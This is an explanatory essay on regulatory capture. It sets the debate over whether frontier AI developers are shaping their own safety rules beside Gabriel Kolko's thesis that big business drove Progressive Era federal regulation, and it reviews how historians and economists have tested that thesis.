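# Regulatory capture in AI policy: the Kolko thesis and AI developers' part in writing their own rules

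## What regulatory capture means and which AI rules are in dispute

Regulatory capture is the steering of rules, or of the officials who make and enforce them, towards the interest of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. The idea dates from soon after the Second World War, as Novak (2014) recounts in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, and has featured in American arguments about economic regulation ever since. In a well-known version from the 1960s, Gabriel Kolko, a historian of the American left, argued that big business itself led the drive for federal regulation in the Progressive Era, the period of reform before the First World War. Critics now make a similar charge against the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

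Critics suspect AI companies of regulatory capture because the companies have asked for rules. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry self-regulator modelled on the one that oversees American broker-dealers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk praised the idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). In September Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the leading American models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release. The executives may simply believe what they say about the danger, but companies seldom volunteer for government supervision, and many people suspect a commercial motive.

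Critics disagree about what Anthropic and OpenAI might gain from warning about AI safety. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the companies were building "a wall or a moat" with safety as the pretext. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency to which companies voluntarily submit models for testing, and now works for a laboratory that tests models for the same companies. He said the companies wanted to set the terms of their own audits and pick the auditors, and were not asking for more oversight from CAISI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, thought the talk of regulation was a way to defuse political pressure. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI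 replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

These are different accusations. Rolfes's moat is the preference of investors and chip suppliers for the firms that look safest, which would protect those firms even without regulation. Dickinson (2026) makes the classic charge in *Law Proofing the Future*: rules written for a new technology entrench incumbents, the firms already established in the market, because large firms are the best organised to shape them. The danger is too much regulation if Dickinson is right and too little if Stosz and Kokotajlo are right, but people use the word "capture" for both.

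### A loose definition and a strict one

For most of the twentieth century, most economists held what scholars call the public-interest account, in which government acts as a benevolent planner and corrects market failures such as monopoly, harm to third parties, or buyers who know far less than sellers. Lancieri and Zingales (2022), in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, trace this account to the British economist Cecil Pigou. Theories of capture challenge it, and how much they undermine it depends a good deal on how one defines capture.

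*Regulatory Capture* (2006), a survey by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, gives a broad and a narrow definition. In the broad sense, capture is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, including taxes and monetary policy. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad definition is useful because it covers legislatures and ministries as well as regulators, but it does not require harm. If an AI company persuaded a legislature to drop a testing requirement that no laboratory could carry out, the company would have captured the legislature under this definition, even if everyone were better off.

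Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a much stricter definition. They speak of capture only where regulation moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This can happen in the law or in its application, so both legislatures and agencies can be captured. A single favour does not count, and neither does a rule that benefits the industry through coincidence, officials' mistakes or bureaucratic drift, or as a by-product of serving the public. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent will make them miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

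Their definition comes with a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should

- state a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account definite enough for others to show it wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift, and acted on the intention effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

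Very few allegations meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now-defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business, and even there they find the airlines' own part hard to prove. Most accusers skip the last requirement and offer a motive instead, but nearly every regulated firm has one.

The public interest is hard to define in AI policy. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to measure it by the settled decisions of democratic majorities or by welfare economics. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that a practical test is whether special interests have pulled policy away from the goals Congress has written into statute. This works for aviation or drugs, but it does not help where Congress has not legislated, and it cannot detect whether industry distorted a statute before it passed. There is also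 no informal consensus on what AI rules should achieve. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report that 17 interviews with AI policy experts produced 14 distinct goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness, fairness and legal certainty, and a rule that serves one of these can easily damage another.

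Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This falls between the other two definitions because it keeps the harm but leaves out the explicit test of intent. They also stress that some industry participation is desirable, particularly in AI, where companies hold much of the technical knowledge. Most of the people they interviewed in early 2024 did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many disliked how much influence the companies had.

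Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency. Weak capture reduces the net benefit of regulation but leaves it above zero, and they suspect it is fairly common. The distinction matters because people who find capture often recommend repeal, even though a weakly captured rule is by definition better than none.

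### Three stories of how it happens

In the oldest account of regulatory capture, Congress creates an agency to restrain an industry, the public loses interest while the industry keeps paying attention, and over the years the agency comes to see matters as the industry does. Samuel Huntington described this happening to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator founded in 1887, in a 1952 paper whose title likened its decline to marasmus, a wasting disease. In 1955 Marver Bernstein generalised the account into a life cycle in which regulatory commissions start out energetic and end up protecting the firms they oversee. The economists Richard McKenzie and Gordon Tullock wrote in a 1978 textbook, quoted by Technology Liberation Front (2010), that regulators who began with good laws "may become pawns of the regulated firms".

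Both Huntington and Bernstein drew on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president, Charles Perkins, not to seek repeal of the act that had created the commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal", and that the older the commission grew, the more it would incline to the railroads' view. Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is little evidence that the commission did side with the railroads, because it records only a prediction by one observer with a stake in the outcome.

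In the second story, the industry wanted the regulation from the beginning. Kolko, writing from the left, presented this as history, while George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist writing from the right, presented it as a general theory. Stigler wrote in 1971 that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article launched the modern literature on regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note that it never used that phrase. The industry typically gains a barrier to entry, a cost that new competitors must bear and that keeps some of them out. According to Wei and colleagues, most people who allege capture in AI have this version in mind, with established firms backing strict rules, such as licensing, to shut out newcomers.

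In the third story, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, the industry instead weakens rules or gets rid of them. An agency may enforce rules feebly or define its jurisdiction to exclude an activity. It may also use pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and federal thrifts they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think that most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned corrosive capture. They suggest it may be easier to organise because lower costs suit nearly every firm in an industry, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms at the expense of others.

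The theory that commissions are captured as they age does not yet apply to AI, because no federal commission has binding powers over the industry. It is useful only as a warning about agencies that Congress might create. The current argument is between the other two accounts, in which companies seek regulation or weaken it, and a single request can fit both. For example, a company that asks Congress for a national safety law may want a light one that overrides stricter state laws.

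### Started, shaped, gained

People who allege capture tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is that firms put the rule on the agenda, and that it would not have come when it did without them. The second is that firms changed what the rule requires, whom it covers or how strictly officials enforce it. The third is that firms are better off with the rule than they would be without it.

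To show that firms started a rule, a historian needs to establish who proposed it, who drafted it, and who was already demanding it when the firms joined in. A chief executive who endorses regulation when a bill is already moving has not started it. To show that firms shaped the rule, the historian can compare successive drafts with the record of what the firms requested. Gains show up in profits, market shares and share prices, but they must always be measured against a stated alternative, since a firm may prefer a mild rule to a harsh one and still want neither.

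Evidence that firms gained from a rule does not show that they started it. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms, once they had paid to comply with the federal limit on cotton dust, stopped pressing for changes to it. He presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out, which would mean that the firms gained from the rule. Carpenter and Moss doubt even the inference about the firms' motive, since a rule can survive unopposed through inertia, through the many obstacles to changing any American law, or because the public likes it. Similarly, Olney's letter, read generously, shows a railroad lawyer who saw how his client, after considering repeal, might instead shape a commission and gain from it.

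In much of the classic literature, scholars infer a rule's origins from who gained by it. Stigler did so openly, holding that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas used the same reasoning in 1987. They found that safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in the South, and concluded that the rules were a device for predation. But as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Finding them therefore doesn't show that a rule was made for their benefit.

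Carpenter and Moss's standard therefore depends mainly on whether the industry intentionally shifted policy at the public's expense. Firms can capture a rule they never wanted. They can also initiate a rule and profit from it without capturing it, if the public benefits too. So AI executives' requests for regulation do little by themselves to show whether capture has occurred. Proof that a safety law had raised their companies' profits would also do little by itself.

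### The AI rules in question

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but also Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute on the safety of these models. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) found no consensus in Congress on what such a law should contain or whether it should pre-empt state laws. The binding rules on frontier safety therefore come from the states. California led with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), and New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in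 court, five months after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on such laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Another order, in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September the five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary accord with the White House, promising internal controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). A White House task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire the auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier bills in Congress: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Democrats take control of both chambers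 in January.

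## Kolko's thesis: big business led the drive for federal regulation

When Kolko began publishing, most American historians described the Progressive Era as a time when reformers brought the trusts under control. In their account, industry had consolidated into monopolies, the public rebelled, and Theodore Roosevelt, William Howard Taft and Woodrow Wilson used federal power to protect ordinary people from men like J. P. Morgan and John D. Rockefeller. This account suited the liberals of the early 1960s. According to *Gabriel Kolko's Unfinished Revolution* (2014), an obituary in the socialist magazine Jacobin, they rarely questioned the idea that the modern state existed to restrain corporations.

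In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), Kolko argued that dominant firms usually started the movement to regulate their own industry and that their leaders then controlled the regulation. In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877-1916* (1965), he made the same case for the railroads, which the earlier book leaves out. By "conservatism" he meant the effort to preserve existing power and social relations, so a new federal agency could be a conservative achievement. He thought historians had assumed that government intervention was progressive without asking who wanted each measure and why.

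Kolko wrote that one can study business's role in federal regulation by looking at whom a law helped or hurt, or at which firms advocated it beforehand and what the final text contained. He used both methods but trusted the second more, which is why his books are full of letters, testimony and minutes.

Kolko called the outcome political capitalism. The German sociologist Max Weber had coined the phrase for something cruder, the making of fortunes through colonial plunder, tax farming and other spoils of politics, which he thought modern Western business had largely outgrown. Kolko meant the use of government to give business the stability, predictability and security that the market had denied it. His definition did not include efficiency. Stability meant an end to ruinous competition and wild swings in trade, predictability meant the ability to plan on fairly calculable expectations, and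 security meant protection from the political attacks that any democracy may produce.

### Competition that mergers could not stop

The rest of Kolko's argument depends on its economic half, because firms that already controlled their markets would have had much less need for federal regulation. Around 1900 nearly everyone who wrote about American industry thought monopoly was inevitable. Socialists were so sure of it that the magazine publisher Gaylord Wilshire criticised the journalist Ida Tarbell for being too hard on Rockefeller, who in his view had only done what the system required. Kolko thought they were all generalising from a few unusual years. Mergers absorbed 1,208 firms in 1899, but the pace fell after 1901 and averaged 100 firms a year from 1905 to 1914. The number of manufacturing firms rose by 29 per cent between 1899 and 1909.

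The merged companies also performed badly. Promoters made their money by selling stock and issued far more of it than the assets justified. U.S. Steel, the largest of the mergers, began in 1901 with a capitalisation of $1,403 million on tangible property worth $676 million. An overcapitalised company needed high prices to pay its dividends, and high prices attracted new competitors. Kolko drew on Arthur Dewing's study of 35 mergers, which found that the separate firms had earned about a fifth more before merging than the combined companies averaged over their first ten years.

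Steel is his fullest example. Through the 1890s steelmakers formed pools, agreements to fix prices or divide up the market, and almost every pool collapsed when a member cheated. U.S. Steel was supposed to succeed where the pools had failed, but some 40 per cent of the industry stayed outside it. In November 1907, with demand falling, U.S. Steel's chairman, Elbert Gary, gathered 49 leaders of the industry at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York, where they agreed not to cut prices without consulting one another. Smaller companies were cutting prices by the following summer, and in February 1909 the industry gave up the arrangement. U.S. Steel's share of national output fell from 61.6 per cent in 1901 to 39.9 per cent in 1920. This decline is much stronger evidence of competition than the number of firms, since hundreds of small companies can coexist with one that sets the price.

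In Kolko's account, the men around Morgan turned to politics after failing in the market. Sometimes they wanted only a private understanding. During the financial panic of 1907, Gary and Henry Clay Frick took a night train to Washington and told Roosevelt that a Wall Street firm would fail unless U.S. Steel bought the firm's shares in a Southern rival, Tennessee Coal and Iron. They did not tell him that the firm had plenty of other collateral, or that it needed about $6 million while the purchase would cost $45 million. Roosevelt promised not to prosecute. Kolko thought such understandings mattered less than the other form of federal regulation, statutes administered by permanent commissions.

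### The railroads

Railroads faced the problem of competition earlier and more severely than any other industry. A line is expensive to build and comparatively cheap to use, so a company with empty cars gains by carrying freight at almost any price. Two companies serving the same cities can easily drive each other towards bankruptcy. From the 1870s managers tried to end these rate wars with pools of their own. No court would enforce a pool, and any member could cheat by paying a large shipper a secret rebate.

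Railroad managers therefore wanted a legally sanctioned pool. Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, based his account of the railroads in the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* on Kolko's research. He quotes a contemporary observer who found that railroad managers generally favoured a confederation "under governmental sanction and control" that would share out competitive traffic.

Kolko's chapter on steel shows why one railroad could not stop giving rebates on its own. When Alexander Cassatt became president of the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1899, he moved to end an old arrangement that often halved Andrew Carnegie's freight rates. Carnegie retaliated by agreeing with another financier to build a railroad to Baltimore that would run parallel to the Pennsylvania for much of the way. If a law had forbidden all railroads to give rebates, Cassatt could have refused Carnegie with much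 less to fear.

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned rebates, required rates to be reasonable and set up the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Elkins Act of 1903 tightened the ban on rebates, and the Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the commission power to set maximum rates. On Kolko's reading, the commission and the railroads cooperated in its early years, and after 1887 the railroads became the leading advocates of more federal regulation. In a passage collected by Robert Bradley, a free-market writer on energy, in MasterResource (2014), Kolko writes that the railroads pressed for federal rules more constantly than the shippers did, and that the shippers were so divided that their agitation often helped the railroads. He concluded that national regulation up to 1916 was "an attempt to create a political capitalism for the sake of the railroads".

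The origins of the 1887 Act fit this conclusion poorly. According to Rothbard, the Act began with a bill that James Hopkins, a Pittsburgh congressman, introduced in 1876 at the request of independent oil producers, who were railroad customers and wanted rebates outlawed. The final Act also prohibited pools, which railroad managers had most wanted to legalize, and later historians have found that the railroads opposed the final bill. The railroads may still have shaped the system after 1887 and profited from it, but that would not mean they started it.

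### Meat inspection

Kolko traced the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, which most people credit to Upton Sinclair's novel about filthy Chicago packing houses, *The Jungle*, to European import restrictions that began decades earlier. Italy restricted imports of American pigs in 1879 because of disease, and France and Germany followed in 1881 and 1883. The big packers depended on exports more than anyone else in the trade. They could not police the hundreds of smaller firms whose diseased meat gave European governments a reason to keep American products out, and only government inspectors could vouch for the whole industry.

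Congress created the Bureau of Animal Industry in 1884 and ordered the inspection of meat for export in 1890. European countries kept their bans on American pork because the 1890 law did not require inspection of live animals. An 1891 Act added that requirement, with fines and prison for violations, and by the end of 1892 six countries had lifted their bans.

The 1891 Act covered the exporters and missed most of the small firms. By 1904 federal inspectors examined 73 per cent of the animals that the four largest packers slaughtered. Those packers resented competitors who escaped inspection, and the number of companies in the trade grew by 52 per cent between 1899 and 1909. In March 1906 J. Ogden Armour, who headed one of the big firms, defended federal inspection in the *Saturday Evening Post* and wrote that it was against his own interest to accept meat from any small packer that was not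 federally inspected.

Senator Albert Beveridge introduced his inspection bill that May. The large packers supported it except for its requirements that they pay for the inspectors and put dates on canned meat. James Wadsworth, who chaired the House Committee on Agriculture, sided with them against Roosevelt and Beveridge, and after a week of stalemate the packers won on both points. Congress voted $3 million for inspection, up from a previous peak of $800,000. George Perkins wrote to his partner Morgan that the Act would practically give the packers "a government certificate for their goods". In August the secretary of agriculture promised the packers the most severe inspection on earth, and the minutes record "loud applause". Sinclair had mainly wanted to help the workers, but they gained little beyond cleaner uniforms.

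Kolko's evidence is strong for the early laws, which were passed at least fifteen years before the scandal and gave the exporters what they had asked for. It is weaker for the 1906 Act. The packers had wanted small firms brought under inspection for years without getting a law, exposés in *The Lancet* in 1904 and *Success Magazine* in 1905 had changed nothing, and Roosevelt had no legislation in mind in March 1906. Once *The Jungle* had made some kind of law likely, the packers had every reason to welcome inspection in public, whatever they thought of it in private. They shaped the Act by winning on costs and dates, but that doesn't show they would have got a law without Sinclair, and later scholars have read their lobbying as largely defensive.

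Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act on the same day. Here too Kolko found that much of the industry supported the law, including wholesale and retail grocers, confectioners and brewers, while makers of patent medicines and whiskey led the opposition. Some supporters were thinking of their rivals, and the butter and margarine makers each saw that officials might interpret the law against the other.

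### Banking and the Federal Trade Commission

In banking the competition was between regions. *Gabriel Kolko's "The Triumph of Conservatism"* (Marx-lover, 2018), a summary by a pseudonymous left-wing reader, quotes Kolko's key passage on this. Before 1913 New York was losing ground to the faster-growing banks of the Midwest and West, both in individual deposits and in balances held for other banks. The big bankers learned from the panic of 1907 that they could no longer manage a crisis by themselves. Kolko summarized the change by saying that the government had gone to Morgan for help in 1895, but Morgan went to the government in 1907. The bankers brought detailed plans and people to carry them out.

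The bankers did not get everything they wanted from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. Kolko wrote that most of the important bankers withheld full support from the bill, sponsored by Representative Carter Glass, but strongly condemned anyone who proposed to fight it. They were bargaining for the best terms they could get, and above all they wanted a law. Kolko concluded that the new system stopped New York's decline as a banking center, and he quoted Glass, who said in 1916 that the Act's supporters had never meant to weaken the city and had expected to strengthen it. However, the New York reserve bank gained much of its dominance during the First World War, when the Treasury found it convenient to run the country's finances from there.

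Companies had a different reason to want a federal trade commission. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbade restraint of trade without clearly defining it, and they wanted to know in advance whether a merger or agreement would land them in court. The Chicago Association of Commerce, whose leading spokesman was the meat-packing attorney Thomas Creigh, lobbied for a commission that would rule on proposed actions. George Rublee, a lawyer on the national Chamber of Commerce's committee on the trusts, drafted a bill that would let a commission order firms to stop using unfair methods of competition. In June 1914 he, the lawyer Louis Brandeis and several others persuaded Wilson to put the bill's main clause into the Federal Trade Commission Act.

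Congress left out the power to give advance advice, but the commissioners, most of whom had business backgrounds, took it anyway in 1915. They relied on an argument from Arthur Eddy, a promoter of trade associations, that a duty to "prevent" unfair methods implied telling firms beforehand what the commission would object to. By the end of its first year the commission had issued 48 rulings of this kind. This may be Kolko's clearest example of an industry gaining through the administration of a law what it had failed to get in the text.

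The same case also shows how divided business was. When the Chamber of Commerce polled its members on giving the commission power to rule on proposed actions, the motion carried by 307 to 306. The National Association of Manufacturers was so split that it took no position. Kolko argued that businesses disagreed about what kind of commission to have, but almost all of them wanted one.

### Why Washington and not the states

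Companies that wanted regulation usually wanted it from the federal government, partly because state rules conflicted. Around 1900 executives of Standard Oil, Rockefeller's company, told the U.S. Industrial Commission, which Congress had set up to study the economy, that inconsistent state regulation was vexatious, and they asked for a law that would let companies incorporate federally. Rockefeller's second choice was for the states to make their laws as nearly uniform as possible, so he wanted federal law at least partly to have one set of rules, whoever wrote them. In 1913 Joseph Davies, who ran the federal Bureau of Corporations, wrote in a memorandum that uniform state laws would remove one of the main arguments for national control.

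Kolko put more weight on politics. State legislatures were closer to farmers, trade unionists and other voters who might demand much harsher rules than Congress would, and nearly all the period's welfare reforms passed in the states. He described national progressivism as "the defense of business against the democratic ferment that was nascent in the states". The railroads, for example, found state regulation punitive and harder to influence than federal regulation. On this argument, a company can sincerely ask for federal regulation and still be trying to reduce the total regulation it faces.

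Companies that wanted a federal law did not always get one. Many heads of insurance companies preferred federal regulation to state regulation, and in 1914 Darwin Kingsley, the president of New York Life, got Congress to consider a constitutional amendment allowing it. The public took no interest and the proposal died. Kolko remarked that the companies had needed another scandal to give a president something to act on. He also conceded that before 1913, outside railroad legislation, much of the progress towards political capitalism had been a by-product of scandals and public enthusiasm for reform. This concession matters because if a company cannot get its law until the public is angry, that anger is part of the explanation for the law, even if the company writes the details.

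### What Kolko did not claim

In Kolko's account, businessmen said publicly that they wanted federal regulation, and politicians agreed because they shared the businessmen's idea of the public good. The two groups had often gone to the same schools, joined the same clubs and married into the same families. Kolko saw no conspiracy in this, and he did not claim that business always got what it asked for or that it had reached all its goals by the First World War.

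Kolko admitted that some businessmen opposed every measure, including those for their own industries. He gave them less weight because a small-town banker or hardware dealer had less influence than Morgan or U.S. Steel. When large firms objected, he thought they were usually haggling over particular clauses. In his view, business never seriously debated whether to have regulation, only "what kind of regulation and by whom".

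These qualifications make the thesis more believable but also harder to disprove. If small firms' opposition doesn't count and large firms' opposition is bargaining, it is hard to see what opposition would count against Kolko. His wording also shifts on whether business started the demand for regulation. In the introduction to *The Triumph of Conservatism*, he says business directed an existing demand and started it only in a number of crucial cases. In the conclusion, he says the businesses involved were the first to propose every important bill. Most of the evidence in his cases supports the introduction.

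### A socialist with libertarian readers

Kolko belonged to a group of left-wing historians who studied how large corporations had adapted to the liberal state and learned to use it. *Gabriel Kolko Revisited* (2013), an essay from the libertarian Future of Freedom Foundation, places him alongside William Appleman Williams, James Weinstein and Martin Sklar, who wrote about "corporate liberalism" or a similar idea. Kolko later wrote mostly about war and foreign policy.

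Libertarians embraced Kolko's early books. They had long argued that competition restrains big business better than government does, and Kolko, a socialist, offered archival evidence that the trusts had been losing to competitors until the state helped them. Rothbard retold the meat-packing case along Kolko's lines under the heading "The Meat Packing Myth". Bradley wrote in MasterResource that he grew up taking Kolko's work at face value because Rothbard did, and Kolko endorsed one of Bradley's books.

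Bradley changed his mind as he read further and came to think that Kolko had fitted the history to a theory, and that in oil and gas it was often the smaller firms, acting through trade associations, that sought and got political favours. He and Roger Donway set out their doubts in *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* and then more harshly in an article that Econlib (2015) summarised. They concluded that Rothbard had been too hasty, perhaps because an attack on big business suited his outlook, and that historians should be extremely wary of quoting Kolko. The Future of Freedom Foundation's essay, replying to an earlier version of their criticism, argues that Kolko's history is not invalid just because he was not a libertarian.

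Libertarians read Kolko's early books as a case for taking government out of the market, but as late as 1973 he was still trying to dissociate himself from these admirers. Although he eventually declared socialism "essentially dead" as a theory and a movement, he never stopped opposing capitalism. In the early books, he denied that the United States had ever had a free market to go back to, given how much federal and local governments had spent on building the railroads, and he thought trying to restore small-scale competition was hopeless. He also doubted that competition would have solved the problem that concerned him, because, he wrote, business had the same power over the other classes of society whether an industry had one firm or twenty.

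## How historians and economists have tested Kolko's thesis

Kolko relied mostly on what businessmen wrote and said. Historians have since reexamined the same letters and testimony, and economists have added evidence that doesn't depend on businessmen's statements, such as share prices and roll-call votes. Both have focused most on the railroads, because the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 set up the first major federal regulatory agency and because Kolko's claim about it was so bold. In his view, nobody pressed harder for federal regulation between 1877 and 1916 than the railroads, not even the farmers and shippers who complained about them.

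### Who wanted the Act of 1887

Harbeson (1967), in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, compared Kolko's account with the accepted one, in which farmers and shippers demanded protection and the railroads bitterly resisted, and listed what Kolko had conceded. Early in his book, Kolko wrote that the movement for federal regulation "was not, in any strict sense, deliberately initiated by the railroads". He also accepted that no law could have passed without shippers' support. He still argued that the railroads had control, because shippers were either silent or divided and the railroads could always find enough of them to pass the kind of law the railroads favoured.

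If Kolko's thesis is right, the Interstate Commerce Act should resemble what the railroads wanted. The historian Edward Purcell, in *Ideas and Interests* (1967), found that many railroad men accepted regulation in principle but fought the bill that became law. They objected above all to the ban on pools and to the long-and-short-haul clause, which forbade a railroad to charge more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. Railroads often did this because an isolated town usually had only one line, while a city like Chicago had several. Purcell traced support for the law to many different business groups that felt threatened, rather than to any single interest.

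Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, modelled the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 as a bargain. In their model the railroads wanted high prices on every route, so they opposed both the ban on pools and the short-haul clause, and they preferred a commission to fixed rules enforced by courts. Shippers opposed pools and did not want a commission, but they split over the short-haul clause, which helped isolated towns and did little for shippers in big cities. The House, where short-haul shippers were strong, backed a bill from John Reagan of Texas. The Senate, where the railroads were strong, backed a milder one from Shelby Cullom of Illinois. The final Act gave the railroads the commission they preferred, but it also included the pooling ban and the short-haul clause.

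Other scholars doubt that railroad economics explains the votes. *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal 1993) examines House roll calls on railroad regulation from 1878 to 1887. In July 1886 the House preferred Reagan's bill to Cullom's by 134 votes to 104. Members from the former Confederate states voted 57 to 4 for Reagan's bill, which would have lost 77 to 100 without them. Poole and Rosenthal also gave each member two scores based on his whole voting record. One score was nearly the same as how often he voted with southern Democrats on other subjects. The scores predicted railroad votes well, and adding railroad capital, the return on it and farmland values improved the predictions only slightly.

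A southern congressman who voted against the railroads was therefore usually voting as he did on silver and the gold standard, against the commercial interests of the Northeast. This counts against Kolko's thesis, since the Act's steadiest supporters were people who generally disliked big corporations. Economic interest still plays a part, though, because Poole and Rosenthal accept that a member's long-term outlook partly reflects bargains among his region's interests.

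Bradley and Donway raised a different objection in *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko*, that railroad executives could accept regulation and still believe in free markets. Kolko reasoned that executives who believed in free markets would have protested, so those who did not must have wanted something else. Bradley and Donway reply that railroads had never been private property in the way a farm or a shop was. They existed by special state charter, and many charters imposed the duties of a common carrier, a business obliged to serve the public. Even Thomas Cooley, perhaps the most laissez-faire jurist of the time, wrote in 1878 that businesses with special privileges from the state were open to some regulation. A railroad president who agreed may simply have been describing the terms under which his company operated.

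Bradley and Donway tested Kolko's thesis only for 1887, because once a commission existed, even a committed supporter of free markets would have had to work with it. The restriction is reasonable, but it leaves Kolko's account of the next three decades untested.

### What investors expected

Economists can avoid the question of whether people were sincere by asking who gained. Their main tool is the event study, in which they infer a rule's effect from how share prices move when news of it arrives. A share's price is roughly today's value of the profits that investors expect the company to earn. If investors learn that a law will permanently add a dollar a year to profits per share, and they discount future money at 5 per cent a year, the price should rise by about $20 at once. Economists therefore don't have to wait decades to see the profits, or separate the law's effect from everything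 else that happens in the meantime.

An event study needs a date on which expectations changed and a way to remove the effect of other news. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) uses two periods. The first is October 1886, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Wabash* that states could not regulate interstate railroad traffic. According to the paper, the ruling ended a ten-year deadlock between the House and the Senate, and Congress had a compromise bill within six weeks. The second is April and May 1887, when the new commission began work and held its first hearings on the short-haul clause, which it soon interpreted strictly.

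They took monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 for six groups of companies. Five were groups of railroads and the sixth was coal-mining companies, which shipped a great deal of freight over short distances. For each group they estimated an equation of this form:

return − interest rate = a + b₁(industrial share prices) + b₂(bank clearings) + b₃(iron output) + b₄(price level) + g₁(*Wabash* months) + g₂(first commission months) + error

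The b terms remove the effect of general business conditions on the shares' returns. The returns that remain in the event months, g₁ and g₂, are the abnormal returns, which measure how much the news changed the companies' value.

Around the *Wabash* ruling, coal shares gained 9.1 per cent, with a standard error of 4.7 points. Southern railroads gained 10.0 per cent and the trunk lines between Chicago and the East 3.3 per cent, each with a standard error of 3.1. Shares in the other three groups of railroads barely moved. In the spring of 1887, the trunk lines gained another 7.7 per cent and coal another 6.7. Over the two events together, Gilligan and colleagues could distinguish gains from chance only for the coal companies, the trunk lines and the southern railroads. They estimate, by what they call a crude calculation, that the railroads as a whole gained $461 million in value.

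Gilligan and colleagues use the short-haul clause to explain how the law enriched both the railroads, which had fought the clause, and their customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a railroad charges $10 a ton from a country town with no other line and $6 a ton from Chicago, where it has rivals. Without the clause, it can cut the Chicago rate to $5 and lose a dollar a ton only on Chicago freight. Now suppose it complies with the clause by charging $7 in both places. If it cuts its rate to $6 to win business in Chicago, it also loses a dollar on every ton from the town. Its rivals face the same problem, so all of them have less reason to undercut one another, and Chicago rates rise without anyone agreeing to a cartel.

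The town's shippers gain from the lower rate. The railroad gains if it earns more from the higher Chicago rate than it loses from the lower town rate, which is more likely when city shippers respond strongly to price and town shippers do not. If the railroads already compete so fiercely in Chicago that none expects to affect the rate, the rate there does not rise and the railroads lose.

This mechanism differs from Kolko's. If the Act had worked by propping up cartels, the railroads whose cartels kept collapsing should have gained most, but they did not. The southern lines, which had the most successful cartel in the country, did well, and a measure of cartel weakness had no reliable effect. Gains were larger where railroads earned high returns, which Gilligan and colleagues took as a sign of monopoly over local traffic, and smaller where farmers had more influence over state regulators.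 The test compared only five groups of railroads, so it can rule out very little.

*The economic incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1990), the version published three years later, also changed half of the result. It still found gains for railroads and shippers as the Act neared passage, but it found that the commission's early rulings on the short-haul clause took back some of the railroads' gains. It called this inconsistent with the idea that the clause was an important mechanism of regulation. The railroad men who had fought the clause may therefore have judged their own interests correctly. Both versions reached the broader conclusion that the Act served several interests rather than one.

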